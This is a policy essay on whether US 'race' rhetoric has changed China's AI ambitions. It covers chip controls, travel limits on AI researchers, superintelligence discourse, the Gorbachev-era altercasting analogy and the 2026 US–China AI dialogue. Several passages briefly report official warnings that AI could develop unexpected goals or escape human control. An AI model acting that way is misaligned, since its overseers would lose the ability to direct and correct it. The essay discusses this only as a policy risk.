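The Chinese government had plans for AI before talk of a race became common in Washington. In May 2016 it issued the *“Internet+” Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan* (later translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology). One of the plan's aims was to "cultivate new momentum for economic development". *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (Triolo and Goodrich, 2018) describes Chinese technology giants that had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets.

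The State Council plan that alarmed Americans followed in July 2017. It set goals in three stages, according to DigiChina's English text, *China’s ‘New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan’* (2017). China was to keep pace with the most advanced countries in AI by 2020, lead in some areas by 2025, and become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. The State Council wanted AI in factories, hospitals, farms and cities, and expected it to help with an ageing population and social stability. It also wanted AI to strengthen national defence, and called for civilian and military researchers to share resources and results.

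None of these goals involves building a machine with general or superhuman intelligence or using AI to dominate another country. So whether Americans' belief was unfounded depends on what they believed. In testimony to the House of Representatives, Beall (2025) distinguished two races with China, one for an economic, military and geopolitical edge and another for superintelligence. Anyone who thought in 2017 that China wanted the edge was right. But the plan did not support the idea that China was pursuing superintelligence, or Altman's claim that year that it had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project".

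Analysts who seem to disagree about China's ambitions are often discussing different races. *China's Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2017), an article in a Chinese trade magazine, described the plan as a bid to lead the world that might take China past the United States. Rendall and colleagues ask more narrowly whether China is trying to reach superintelligence first, and find no clear sign that it is. They see less secrecy and fewer technology controls than in the nuclear arms race, and they note that China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it were racing. Two of them had already concluded in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that no such race was under way.

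Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke reached a similar view in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, published by The Wire China in 2025. They found that China's top leaders had not made AGI a national target and that most of the country's influential policy advisers doubted it was close. They saw no sign of major investment in anything like a Manhattan Project.

The qualification "in public" matters, because the real Manhattan Project was secret. But a crash programme would need many advanced chips, which China is short of, so the government would probably have to concentrate them in a few laboratories. Its declared policy is to spread AI as widely as possible. According to *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026), the government aims to integrate AI across 90 per cent of the economy by 2030. Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026) lists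 mining, aerial work and disaster response among its priorities. Xinhua is the state news agency, so this is evidence only of the official position. Data on who receives China's best chips would be more informative.

It is also hard to say that Americans had the idea of a contest first. The State Council justified its 2017 plan partly by observing that the major developed countries were already treating AI as a strategic technology. In *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2021), the political scientist Jinghan Zeng argues that the central government presents AI as a security matter to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. Zeng attributes this to old anxieties about Chinese technology and to the Communist Party's need to protect its rule, with great-power tension adding to both. Talk of competition in Chinese documents may therefore be better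 evidence of how Beijing gets its own officials to act than of its intentions towards the United States.

### American moves and Chinese responses

The table lists the main American moves and events since 2022 and what China did afterwards. China's later steps were not necessarily responses, so the last column gives only the most modest explanation for each.

| Date | American move or event | Later Chinese step | Most modest reading that fits |
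|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Controls on advanced chips | Stronger push for self-reliance | Conduct |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | Rules for generative AI, and faster work on Chinese models | Conduct |
| July 2025 | *Winning the Race* action plan | A governance plan calling for "global solidarity" on AI | None needed |
| January 2026 | Easier sales of Nvidia's H200 chip | Limits on importing it | Conduct, possibly interest |
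| 2025–26 | Meta buys the AI company Manus | Reversal of the deal, and travel limits on AI specialists | Conduct |
| September 2026 | Trump says "whoever wins AI wins" | Official criticism of confrontation, then a Party journal's warning about AI | None needed |

The reaction to ChatGPT is the best studied of these. Zeng (2025), in *ChatGPT as a security threat*, finds that ChatGPT's success made people in China anxious about falling behind the United States and about threats to the Party's ideology and rule. The government introduced rules to keep generative AI from disturbing domestic stability and tried to improve China's own technology. The success of the Chinese company DeepSeek then caused similar anxiety in the United States. Chinese scholars linked ChatGPT to national power at the time. *A Reshaped World?*, CSIS's translation of an article from Huaqiao University, argues that leadership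 in AI will affect a country's productivity, influence over technical standards and control of information.

This security dilemma fits the conduct reading. It began when OpenAI released a commercial chatbot, which did not involve treating China as an enemy. The episode therefore shows that American capability can alarm Chinese officials, but it does not show whether American rhetoric can. The new rules, which were half of the response, do not look like racing.

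Chips are a better test because the American government acted directly against China by controlling their export. The State Council had already listed high-end chips among China's weaknesses in 2017, five years before the controls, but the controls gave China a much stronger reason to address the problem. Abiri cites the official account of a Politburo session in April 2025, at which Xi Jinping called for self-reliance, a strong focus on applications and the "orderly development" of AI. Funding has also grown, and Amadori and colleagues cite the state-owned Bank of China's announcement of 1 trillion yuan of investment. But the amount doesn't show what the government hopes to do with the AI it pays for.

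*Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (Paraná, 2026), published in the state magazine *Beijing Review*, describes a loop in which American restrictions strengthen China's drive for self-reliance, and Chinese advances then persuade people in Washington that they need stronger restrictions. As in Jervis's spirals, the conflict can escalate without either side wanting it to.

China limited imports of the H200 after the United States eased its controls, which is more revealing. If China had sought its own chips only because it couldn't buy American ones, it should have welcomed the H200. The interest reading would predict the limits if self-sufficiency had become a goal in its own right, but a simpler explanation is that China didn't want to depend on a supplier that had already cut it off once. Sacks had also openly recommended the sales as a way to keep Chinese companies reliant on American technology.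 China's caution was reasonable, since the United States tightened its controls again in November 2026. The limits also help Chinese chipmakers by keeping a competitor out. To establish a change of interest, a researcher would need to find China still spending heavily on self-sufficiency after years of reliable supply.

### Keeping researchers at home

China has also begun to restrict travel by its AI specialists. By 2025 it had told leading figures in AI to avoid travelling to the United States, according to a Reuters report that Amadori and colleagues cite. Since early 2026 it has required some top researchers at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get permission before going abroad. In September officials began telling certain executives in AI and chipmaking that their spouses and children needed permission too, even for short trips. Newtalk's *怕都跑去美國？* (2026), a Taiwanese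 account of Bloomberg's reporting, says the aim is to keep technology and expertise from reaching the United States, but that the measures are not a complete ban and may not apply to every family.

Beijing used to restrict travel mainly for executives of state companies, scientists in sensitive fields and some leading academics. New rules that took effect on 15 September went further. AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reports that they include exit bans on people the authorities consider a danger to industrial or technological security.

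Rendall and colleagues treat the lack of secrecy and technology controls as a sign that no race is under way. These steps weaken that argument, because China now has more of both. But a business deal seems to have prompted them. According to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026), another account of the Bloomberg report, officials became more worried about losing technology and talent after Meta bought Manus for $2 billion. They eventually made Meta undo the purchase. A government could want to keep its best engineers for purely economic reasons, so the travel limits are poor evidence that China has a new ambition, though they are good evidence that its conduct has changed.

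### Chinese talk of superintelligence

If American race talk had changed what China wants, the clearest sign would be a Chinese decision to try to build superintelligence before the United States does. Some people in China have begun to discuss superintelligence more openly, and Alibaba declared it a goal in 2025. Analysts interviewed for NBC News' *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025) attributed this to the company's business interests, since Alibaba dominates cloud computing in China and more ambitious AI needs more of it. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said that "in reality, they're selling cloud services".

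Other companies have since gone further. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the Chinese AI company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improving AI "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously, but not yet superintelligence. Their ambitions could have come from American companies without any influence from American officials, because engineers who see AI speeding up research elsewhere will want to try it.

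The Party's own publications have taken up the subject too. In January 2026 its main newspaper, People's Daily, published *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (2026), a conversation with the AI researcher Zeng Yi about why the world was paying attention to superintelligence. In November *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI with goals humans did not expect and might threaten human survival. Sheehan considers this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

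The danger described in the *Qiushi* article is AI itself, whereas a government that had adopted the American framing would probably warn about coming second. However, the article did not call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view. In an interview with China Daily, which Macau Post Daily reprinted as *Superintelligence development*, the interviewee worried that superintelligence might be "super-malevolent", and the headline included the phrase "better slow than sorry".

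The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the risks that American researchers describe. That report and *Qiushi*'s warning make it harder to believe VandeHei's September 2026 claim that China's leaders do not worry much about AI escaping human control. Leaders who feared losing control of superintelligence would have a reason not to rush towards it, though American officials have heard the same warnings and many still want to race.

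### Whether China has accepted the role

The role reading requires China to respond as a contestant in the race the United States describes, but Chinese officials publicly refuse to. In September 2026 Amodei argued that any slowdown should preserve the American lead over China. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would harm the governance of AI (Chen 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, in the state-run *Global Times*). However, a government that was racing in secret would probably take the same official position.

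Chinese scholars have more varied reasons for rejecting the framing. Some doubt that the United States is pursuing the right goal, which gives them little reason to want China to pursue it too. Di Dongsheng expects America's "AI bubble" to burst, according to the translator's introduction to Di in *China's AI Strategy*, which contrasts the American pursuit of superintelligence with China's more practical approach. When Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the words "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", the scholar Jiang Yuhao argued that a new name would not solve the technology's economic problems. One of these, as summarised in ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), is that AI has made software developers and data centre operators more productive but has done little for other industries.

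Chinese strategists still show signs of rivalry with the United States. In a separate article in *International Affairs*, Zeng (2025) finds that American success in AI is a major source of anxiety for them and has sped up Chinese plans. The Chinese military also treats American ideas and practices as a model to copy. But Zeng finds considerable admiration for the American lead, and more discussion of catching up than of overtaking. Interaction has influenced Chinese aims, but partly through imitation, which can happen without either country treating the other as an enemy.

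Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, has used the language closest to enmity. In September 2026 Chen warned that others could use AI for "cognitive warfare against China" and threaten its political system and ideology. A power that wanted to destroy China's political system would be close to an enemy in Wendt's sense. But the fear is much older than the race framing, since Chinese people were already learning decades ago that Americans wanted to corrupt their culture.

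In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University argues that race talk encourages policymakers to interpret even precautions as offensive moves. Xiao adds that an AI system may fail in a way that looks like a deliberate attack, which is more dangerous when the two governments already expect the worst. This is a plausible account of how the two countries could come to treat each other as enemies. But it does not identify a Chinese decision that officials made because of American race talk, and a historian would need at least one to show that the framing had changed what China wants.

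### Whether it would have happened anyway

Even where American policy changed Chinese conduct, the race framing may have played only a small part. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chip controls caused 40 per cent of the rise in Chinese chip spending since 2022, and that a quarter of this effect came from restrictions American officials would not have imposed without the race framing. The framing would then account for 10 per cent of the rise. The rest would have come from the security worries behind the other controls and causes inside China.

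Commercial competition is one of those causes. DigiChina's *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017), the analysis that accompanied the translation of the 2017 plan, describes Chinese cities where every mid-sized technology company seemed to want its own self-driving car and subway advertisements offered English lessons taught by AI. These companies would have sought customers and investors whatever Americans said about China.

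AI could also help with problems that have little to do with the United States. China's population has fallen for four years in a row, which VandeHei thinks helps explain the government's enthusiasm for robots. Youth unemployment is 19 per cent, and domestic demand is weak. The 2017 plan already mentioned ageing, so this motive predates the chip controls. In November 2026, officials quoted in China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026) still described AI mainly as a source of economic growth.

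Party rule explains parts of China's AI policy that a race does not. Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, argues that China's pursuit of AI cannot be separated from the need to preserve the Party's control. This need would explain why China regulates chatbots while promoting them. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) likewise says Beijing's most immediate fear is that people will use AI to tear society apart. A government with this fear would want powerful AI that it could supervise, even if the United States had no AI industry.

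The wider US–China rivalry is the hardest explanation to separate from the race framing. Paraná calls the AI dispute the latest stage of a longer one over telecommunications, semiconductors and digital platforms. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which adds a territorial conflict to the commercial one. Military worries alone could have led to the chip controls, so China might have tried to make its own chips even without any talk of an AI race.

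Comparing industries could help separate these causes. VandeHei reports that China installed more than half of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, and that the Chinese company DJI has over 70 per cent of the global drone market. Electric vehicles are another state priority. Xinhua's *China unveils roadmap for AI, NEV industrial upgrading* (2026) presents policies for cars, robots, factories and AI computing as parts of one programme. China evidently tries to lead industries even when the United States doesn't frame them as a race with a single prize.

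A proper test would compare state support for advanced chips with support for a less restricted industry, such as industrial robots, before and after the American export controls of October 2022. If both rose by a similar amount, general industrial policy would be the likelier cause. If support for chips rose much faster, the controls probably made a difference. The comparison would be imperfect, because the United States restricted chips for their importance, and China might have increased its support for them anyway. Other possible comparisons, such as electric cars and drones, have also faced American barriers.

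Researchers could also compare China with other countries. VandeHei counts 52 mentions of AI in China's five-year plan of March 2026, about five times as many as in the previous one. The increase could reflect American pressure, or it could reflect how much more useful AI became between the two plans. If governments that nobody accuses of racing increased their attention to AI just as sharply, the technology itself would be the better explanation. Researchers would still need records of internal debates to learn China's motives. The most useful record would be of a Chinese official arguing for a new goal, such as reaching superintelligence first, on the grounds that the Americans were trying to do so.

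### What the evidence supports so far

The best-supported reading is that the race framing has changed China's conduct rather than its aims. American chip controls made self-reliance more urgent for China, and fear of losing technology to the United States led it to restrict its own researchers. In both cases, China's actions fit aims it already had in 2017. It is uncertain how much the framing itself contributed to these changes.

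The evidence for the interest reading is weak. China's reluctance to buy American chips could be an early sign of a change, but ordinary caution explains it equally well, and most of the talk about superintelligence comes from companies or takes the form of warnings. The role reading fits an older rivalry over technology and political systems better than a race to superintelligence, which the Chinese government shows little sign of having joined. The broad American belief that China wanted to lead in AI was true from the start, but as of December 2026 the narrower belief that it is racing to superintelligence has not yet come true.

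The race framing could still change what China wants from AI. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the American narrative takes hold. Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* points out that Chinese leaders also hear American claims that whoever falls behind will be permanently subjugated. If they believed this, they might try to catch up, or to stop AI development altogether. One early sign of a race would be an end to China's openness. In 2017 the State Council made open-source sharing a principle of its plan, and Chinese companies still give away some of their best models, which would make little sense for a country seeking a decisive and lasting lead. A company might stop releasing its models for commercial reasons, but a government order to keep the best models secret would be much stronger evidence that China's aims had changed, especially if officials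 also moved scarce chips into a few laboratories.

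## Changing a rival's intentions by treating it differently

If a government's treatment of a rival can make the rival more hostile, different treatment might make it less so. Wendt argued in 1992 that a state can try to do this through altercasting, a term he borrowed from the sociologists Eugene Weinstein and Paul Deutschberger. Altercasting means treating another party as if it already had the role one wants it to take. For example, a teacher might put a disruptive pupil in charge of the classroom equipment, hoping he will start to behave like someone people trust.

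In the mirror theory of identity, Alter's view of itself reflects how Ego treats it, so Ego can begin to change that view by treating Alter differently. Wendt sets two conditions for a deliberate change of role. A state needs a reason to think of itself in new terms, usually a situation that it can't handle with its old self-image, and the penalties that others would impose for leaving the old role must not outweigh the rewards.

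States can improve their relations without planning to, by cooperating for selfish reasons until the habit changes what they want. Wendt thinks this is slow and rarely starts between states that deeply distrust each other, because cooperation would leave each of them vulnerable. Altercasting is meant for such relationships.

### Four stages

Wendt divides the process into four stages and illustrates them with the "New Thinking" of Mikhail Gorbachev, who led the Soviet Union from 1985.

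In the first stage, agreement about the state's identity breaks down. Soviet identity had rested on Lenin's theory of imperialism, in which conflict between capitalist and socialist states was inevitable. Wendt gives three main reasons why Soviet officials stopped agreeing on this in the 1980s. The state could not keep up with the West economically, technologically or militarily, and the government was losing legitimacy at home. The West had also assured the Soviet Union that it did not intend to invade, which made a change of role less dangerous.

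In the second stage, people examine the old ideas and ask which of their own practices have sustained them. Gorbachev rejected the belief that conflict was unavoidable and, perhaps more importantly in Wendt's view, recognised how far aggressive Soviet behaviour had sustained the conflict.

In the third stage, the state begins to act differently. The Soviet Union could not leave the role of enemy just by changing its own thinking, because Western governments would go on treating it as one. It had to change their thinking too, and Wendt thinks the fastest way is to take unilateral steps, which don't depend on a bargain, and self-binding ones, which are hard to reverse. These steps must be large enough that the other side can't ignore them. Gorbachev's government spoke of taking away the West's "excuse" for distrust.

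In the fourth stage, the other side rewards the new behaviour, which encourages more of it. Without a reward, the state that moved first gets the "sucker" payoff, like the lone cooperator in a prisoner's dilemma, and the experiment soon ends.

Wendt analysed Gorbachev's New Thinking as if it followed a plan, though he noted that it might have been largely improvised.

### What Gorbachev gave up

Gorbachev made his first large gesture in August 1985, when the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons and invited the United States to do the same. American officials dismissed the offer as propaganda, partly because the Soviet Union had just finished a series of tests and would lose little by pausing. The United States kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987.

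Gorbachev's later steps were harder to dismiss. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of December 1987 abolished a class of ground-launched missiles. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles under the treaty and the United States 846, and Soviet officials let American inspectors in to check. In December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 within two years, whatever other states did. The plan included withdrawing 50,000 troops and 5,000 tanks from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, where they would have been most useful for a surprise attack on Western Europe. The last Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989. Soviet forces had intervened in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, but they did not intervene when communist governments fell across Eastern Europe in the autumn of 1989.

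Western leaders responded unevenly. In Moscow in May 1988, Ronald Reagan said that his description of the Soviet Union as an "evil empire" belonged to another time. But George H. W. Bush's administration began 1989 with a long review of whether to trust Gorbachev. In July 1991 Gorbachev went to the London summit of the leading industrial democracies hoping for large-scale aid, but did not receive it.

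### Decline, ideas or signals

Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth gave the best-known materialist explanation in "Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War" (2000–01). They argued that the Soviet economy had been falling behind since the 1970s while carrying a far heavier military burden than the American economy. Isolation also put it at a growing disadvantage, because Western companies increasingly spread research and production across several countries and Soviet companies could not join in. In their view, these pressures made retreat the most likely policy, and even many conservative officials accepted the need for it. They thought ideas played some part, but that scholars had exaggerated it.

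Robert English replied in "Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End" (2002) that decline left Soviet leaders with several options, including tighter discipline at home and continued confrontation abroad, and that Gorbachev's choice depended on what he and his advisers believed. English had already traced New Thinking to reform-minded intellectuals who came to admire much about the West during the thaw after Stalin's death, long before the worst of the economic trouble. He also distrusted hard-liners' later recollections that they had seen the need for retreat.

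Kydd's explanation, that Gorbachev used costly signals, concerns the other side of the relationship and why the West came to trust the Soviet Union.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence for it | Evidence that fits less well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic decline | Retreat as costs rise, whoever is in charge | Growth slowed before Gorbachev took office, and many conservatives accepted cuts | In 1979, with growth already slowing, the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan |
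| New ideas | Policy changes when people with different beliefs take over | The ideas were older than the crisis, and policy changed sharply under Gorbachev | The same ideas had little influence while the economy was growing well |
| Costly signals | Western trust rises after costly steps, and little after cheap ones | The West dismissed the test moratorium but took the later cuts seriously | The model does not explain why Soviet aims differed from those of earlier governments |
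| Altercasting | Western governments take on a new role and begin to want different things | Reagan stopped calling the Soviet Union evil | Western governments gave limited aid and kept their alliance |

Decline and ideas are easier to combine as explanations than the dispute suggests, since Wendt himself lists decline among the causes of the first stage. Decline explains why Soviet leaders were looking for a new policy. It explains less well why they gave up so much, including control of Eastern Europe, which earlier leaders had used force to keep. English's account of the intellectuals' ideas explains that better. But those intellectuals had been available for twenty years before anyone in power wanted their advice, so their ideas probably would not have changed policy without the crisis.

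Kydd and Wendt disagree about what happened in the West, and the evidence supports Kydd on that point. Western governments treated the Soviet Union differently because they had come to believe that it was less dangerous. There is little sign that their own goals changed. They had long wanted Soviet forces to leave Eastern Europe, and in 1990 they obtained a united Germany inside NATO. Gorbachev changed the West's conduct, but Soviet interests changed more than Western ones, largely through arguments inside the Soviet Union.

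This makes the case weaker evidence for altercasting than Wendt hoped in 1992, though a change in conduct alone can still make a rival less dangerous. The case also shows that what a state gives up by making a gesture matters more than how new the gesture is. The test moratorium was unilateral but easy to reverse.

### Whether diplomats change by taking part

Gorbachev's reforms changed a relationship within about five years. Alastair Iain Johnston studied a slower process in *Social States* (2008). He examined whether taking part in international security institutions between 1980 and 2000 changed Chinese officials' behaviour or their views. China was a hard case, because Johnston's earlier work had found that Chinese strategists traditionally reasoned much like realists.

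Johnston distinguishes three processes. In mimicking, newcomers copy what others do because they do not yet know how to behave. In social influence, a government conforms in public to win approval or avoid embarrassment, but its private opinion stays the same. In persuasion, officials come to believe something new. Only persuasion could support the interest reading, since a state that copies others or avoids embarrassment may still want what it wanted before.

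His evidence for mimicking comes from disarmament talks in Geneva, which China joined in 1980. China gradually built up the specialised staff and routines that other delegations had, and began to produce the same kinds of papers.

The main case of social influence is the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. China had carried out 45 nuclear tests and the United States more than a thousand, so a ban would make it harder for China to catch up. China still signed in September 1996. Johnston found no payment or threat that could explain this, and concluded that Chinese leaders did not want China to be seen obstructing a treaty that most states supported.

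Johnston studied persuasion in the ASEAN Regional Forum, an Asia-Pacific security forum that first met in 1994. Chinese officials initially suspected that the United States would use it to pressure China. Within a few years, some of the Chinese diplomats responsible for the forum were arguing that states could improve their security together, an idea that is hard to reconcile with realism. Persuasion can't be observed directly, so Johnston used interviews and documents to trace how officials' arguments changed, and checked whether threats, rewards or new information about Chinese interests could explain the change instead.

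Learning that the forum was harmless would explain why the diplomats stopped opposing it, but not why they began to defend the principle behind it to colleagues at home. They may also have had a career interest in defending an institution that gave them work, and interviews are not a good way to rule that out.

The effect on national policy was limited. In the late 1990s China announced a "new security concept" that used some of the same ideas. But the diplomats Johnston describes were a small group in the Foreign Ministry, and the armed forces had much less contact with the forum. The diplomats' new views, whether or not they lasted, did not stop China from taking control of Scarborough Shoal, which the Philippines also claims, in 2012, or from starting to build military bases on artificial islands in the South China Sea soon afterward.

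Johnston's findings suggest only modest hopes for any dialogue about AI. Regular meetings might change how the participants think, but national policy will change only if those participants can influence the people who control the chips and the armed forces. He also expected persuasion to work best in small, informal groups that decide by consensus. A formal meeting between two delegations with prepared positions is small but has few of the other advantages.

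### The September dialogue and the November summit

The United States and China had talked about AI before 2026. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

In September 2026 Xi made a state visit to Washington, where the two governments agreed to set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their published texts, which are almost identical and both describe the purpose as exchanging views on "risks and benefits". But the American text calls it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Donald Trump prefers this new term and that the White House said the two sides had agreed to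 use it. The Chinese text, however, calls it the "AI Dialogue".

The Chinese government put more weight on a name for the whole relationship. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists first an agreement to build a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on constructive strategic stability* (2026) reports that Xi and Trump reached this agreement over tea at the White House. Offering a rival a name for a better relationship, and speaking as if the rival had already accepted it, is the verbal part of altercasting. American officials took up some of the wording. In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "constructive relationship" but left out strategic stability.

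Bessent gave the fullest description of what the dialogue would do. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release, and that he wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". That aim fits the conduct reading. Gorbachev went further by accepting that his own country's behaviour was part of the problem. Neither Bessent's reported remarks nor the Chinese accounts of the two summits contain such an admission.

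Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and accounts of what they agreed about AI differ considerably:

- Bessent told CNBC the next day that both leaders agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).
- The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention military decisions. It reports Xi as saying that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, and presents this as Xi's view. The agreement it does record is to draw up an action plan for strategic stability.
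- The financial news site BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on minimum safeguards and discussed superintelligence without defining it.
- Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) emphasises the disagreement stated in its headline.

These accounts are compatible, since leaders can agree in conversation on something that one government chooses not to publish, but they describe different commitments. Keeping AI under human control could mean preventing systems from acting on their own anywhere, while Bessent's version concerns only armed forces. Even that version is loose, because an officer who approves hundreds of targets an hour from a software-generated list is, in a sense, involved in each decision. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep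 humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the military understanding would work.

### Gestures or words

Few of the commitments made in 2026 require either government to give something up or limit what it can do later. Either could attend a dialogue, praise human control and set up a telephone line while trying to build a decisive weapon. Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report through the incident channel, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements left out who would staff the channel and what would follow an alert.

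Measures that require little of either government can still be useful. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, talk alone can sometimes stop an arms race between players who would both prefer to avoid one. A working channel could also keep either government from mistaking a faulty AI system for an attack, whatever the two governments intend. The analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) saw no major breakthrough in September but valued the working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating.

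A government could also use the incident channel later to report a serious failure in one of its own laboratories before the other side found out. This gesture would carry a risk, because it would give a rival information about the government's weaknesses. Detailed reports like this would be better evidence of its intentions than the agreement to set up the channel.

Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) describes the two leaders holding hands and briefly hugging at their Shenzhen meeting. But the new American rule on remote access to chips took effect the same day. Analysts interviewed for CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new controls would test the improvement in relations. A Chinese official who judges intentions by costly actions would give more weight to the controls than to the hug, because the controls cost American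 companies sales.

But the controls don't show that the diplomacy is insincere. Bessent has said openly that the two countries will compete over AI and reduce its risks at the same time, and the United States and the Soviet Union did much the same with nuclear weapons. Different parts of the American government handle the controls and the diplomacy, and the rule had causes separate from the diplomacy, including the Megaspeed scandal.

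During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted exports of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. They did not relax these controls substantially until 1990, after most of Gorbachev's concessions, and abolished the committee only in 1994. Export controls can therefore outlast much of the hostility that produced them. If the American controls on China stayed in place for several years after large and verified Chinese concessions, that would be stronger evidence that the United States wanted to hold China back as an end in itself.

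### A step of the Gorbachev kind in AI

An AI equivalent of Gorbachev's cuts would have to limit what the state taking the step could do. His withdrawals were also convincing because satellites could see tanks leaving East Germany and rebuilding a disbanded division takes years. AI models are harder to limit because people can copy them in minutes and hide the copies. The large data centres used to train them are easier to count and inspect, so a convincing step would probably involve computing power or the people who control it.

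| Possible step | Why a hostile state would avoid it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Admitting foreign inspectors to the largest data centres | They might discover a secret programme | The programme could move to an undeclared site, and inspectors might steal trade secrets |
| Limiting the computing power used for any one model for a year, with inspection | It would give up a chance to pull ahead | Better methods could produce stronger models within the limit |
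| Requiring human approval for each AI-assisted strike, and letting the rival observe exercises | Its forces would react more slowly in a war | New software could remove the requirement overnight |
| Selling the rival advanced chips | It would strengthen the rival | The seller earns money and may want the rival to depend on it |

The last row shows why American sales of the H200 chip did little to reassure China. A government that cared only about profit and influence would have made the same sales, so they gave China almost no evidence of whether the United States was hostile. The first two steps would be more informative, because a state racing for a decisive lead would have strong reasons to refuse them.

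The 2026 agreements include nothing like the first two steps, which is unsurprising given Wendt's conditions. Soviet leaders had a failing economy and an official doctrine that many of them no longer believed. American leaders, by contrast, think they are ahead in AI, and Chinese leaders think their strategy is working, so neither government has an obvious reason to see its role differently. A serious AI accident might give them one. In his 1999 book, Wendt lists "common fate" among four factors that can move states towards friendship, and a shared fear of losing control of AI could have that effect, but only if both governments feared the technology more than they feared each other.

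### If the rival takes advantage

The obvious objection is that a hostile state would accept the concession and give nothing in return. If the United States limited its AI training for a year while China was secretly racing, the limit would help China catch up. A government that plans for the worst case would rule out any such step, and even one that acts on probabilities might think the risk too high.

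How likely a rival can be to be hostile before concessions stop being worthwhile depends partly on how the government makes them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that state A would gain 20 from a full set of concessions if its rival B reciprocated and lose 60 if B exploited them. If A makes all the concessions at once, its expected result is positive only when the chance that B is hostile is below 0.25. Now suppose A divides them into six equal monthly steps and stops as soon as B fails to match one. A then loses only 10 if B is hostile and never reciprocates, so the plan is worth trying if the chance of hostility is below about 0.67.

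The threshold depends on how quickly A can detect cheating. If A needs three months to find out that B has not really matched a step, A will have taken three steps and lost 30, and the threshold falls to 0.4. Inspection is therefore almost as useful as caution. Detecting cheating in time is particularly difficult with AI, because a hidden training run could finish before anyone noticed it.

Kydd's model implies that small steps have a disadvantage: a hostile state might match several minor concessions in order to win a large one later, so its early cooperation would reveal little. A government that wants to learn about its rival has to raise the stakes at some point, and it can limit its loss only by making sure that the rival has also given up something significant by then.

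The psychologist Charles Osgood worked out a strategy of this kind in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). He advised the United States to announce each step in advance, invite a response without demanding a particular one, and take larger risks only as the Soviet Union reciprocated. The United States should continue for a while even without a response, because a suspicious rival will probably dismiss the first gesture, but no step should weaken its ability to retaliate against a nuclear attack. In June 1963 John F. Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Eight weeks later, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such tests. Negotiations had been going on for years, so Kennedy's announcement was not the only cause. But the United States gave up little by making it, and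 Kennedy clearly stated the condition under which the commitment would end.

Osgood's condition about retaliation is the hardest to apply to AI. Gorbachev could withdraw tanks because Soviet nuclear weapons still protected the country from invasion. If a lead in AI brings only economic and ordinary military advantages, nuclear weapons would protect the United States and China in the same way, and each could risk losing a little by going first. According to the dominance doctrine, however, the leader in AI could eventually disarm a nuclear power, so a country might never recover from a concession that set it back a few months. Officials who believe this will reject even small steps unless inspection is very reliable.

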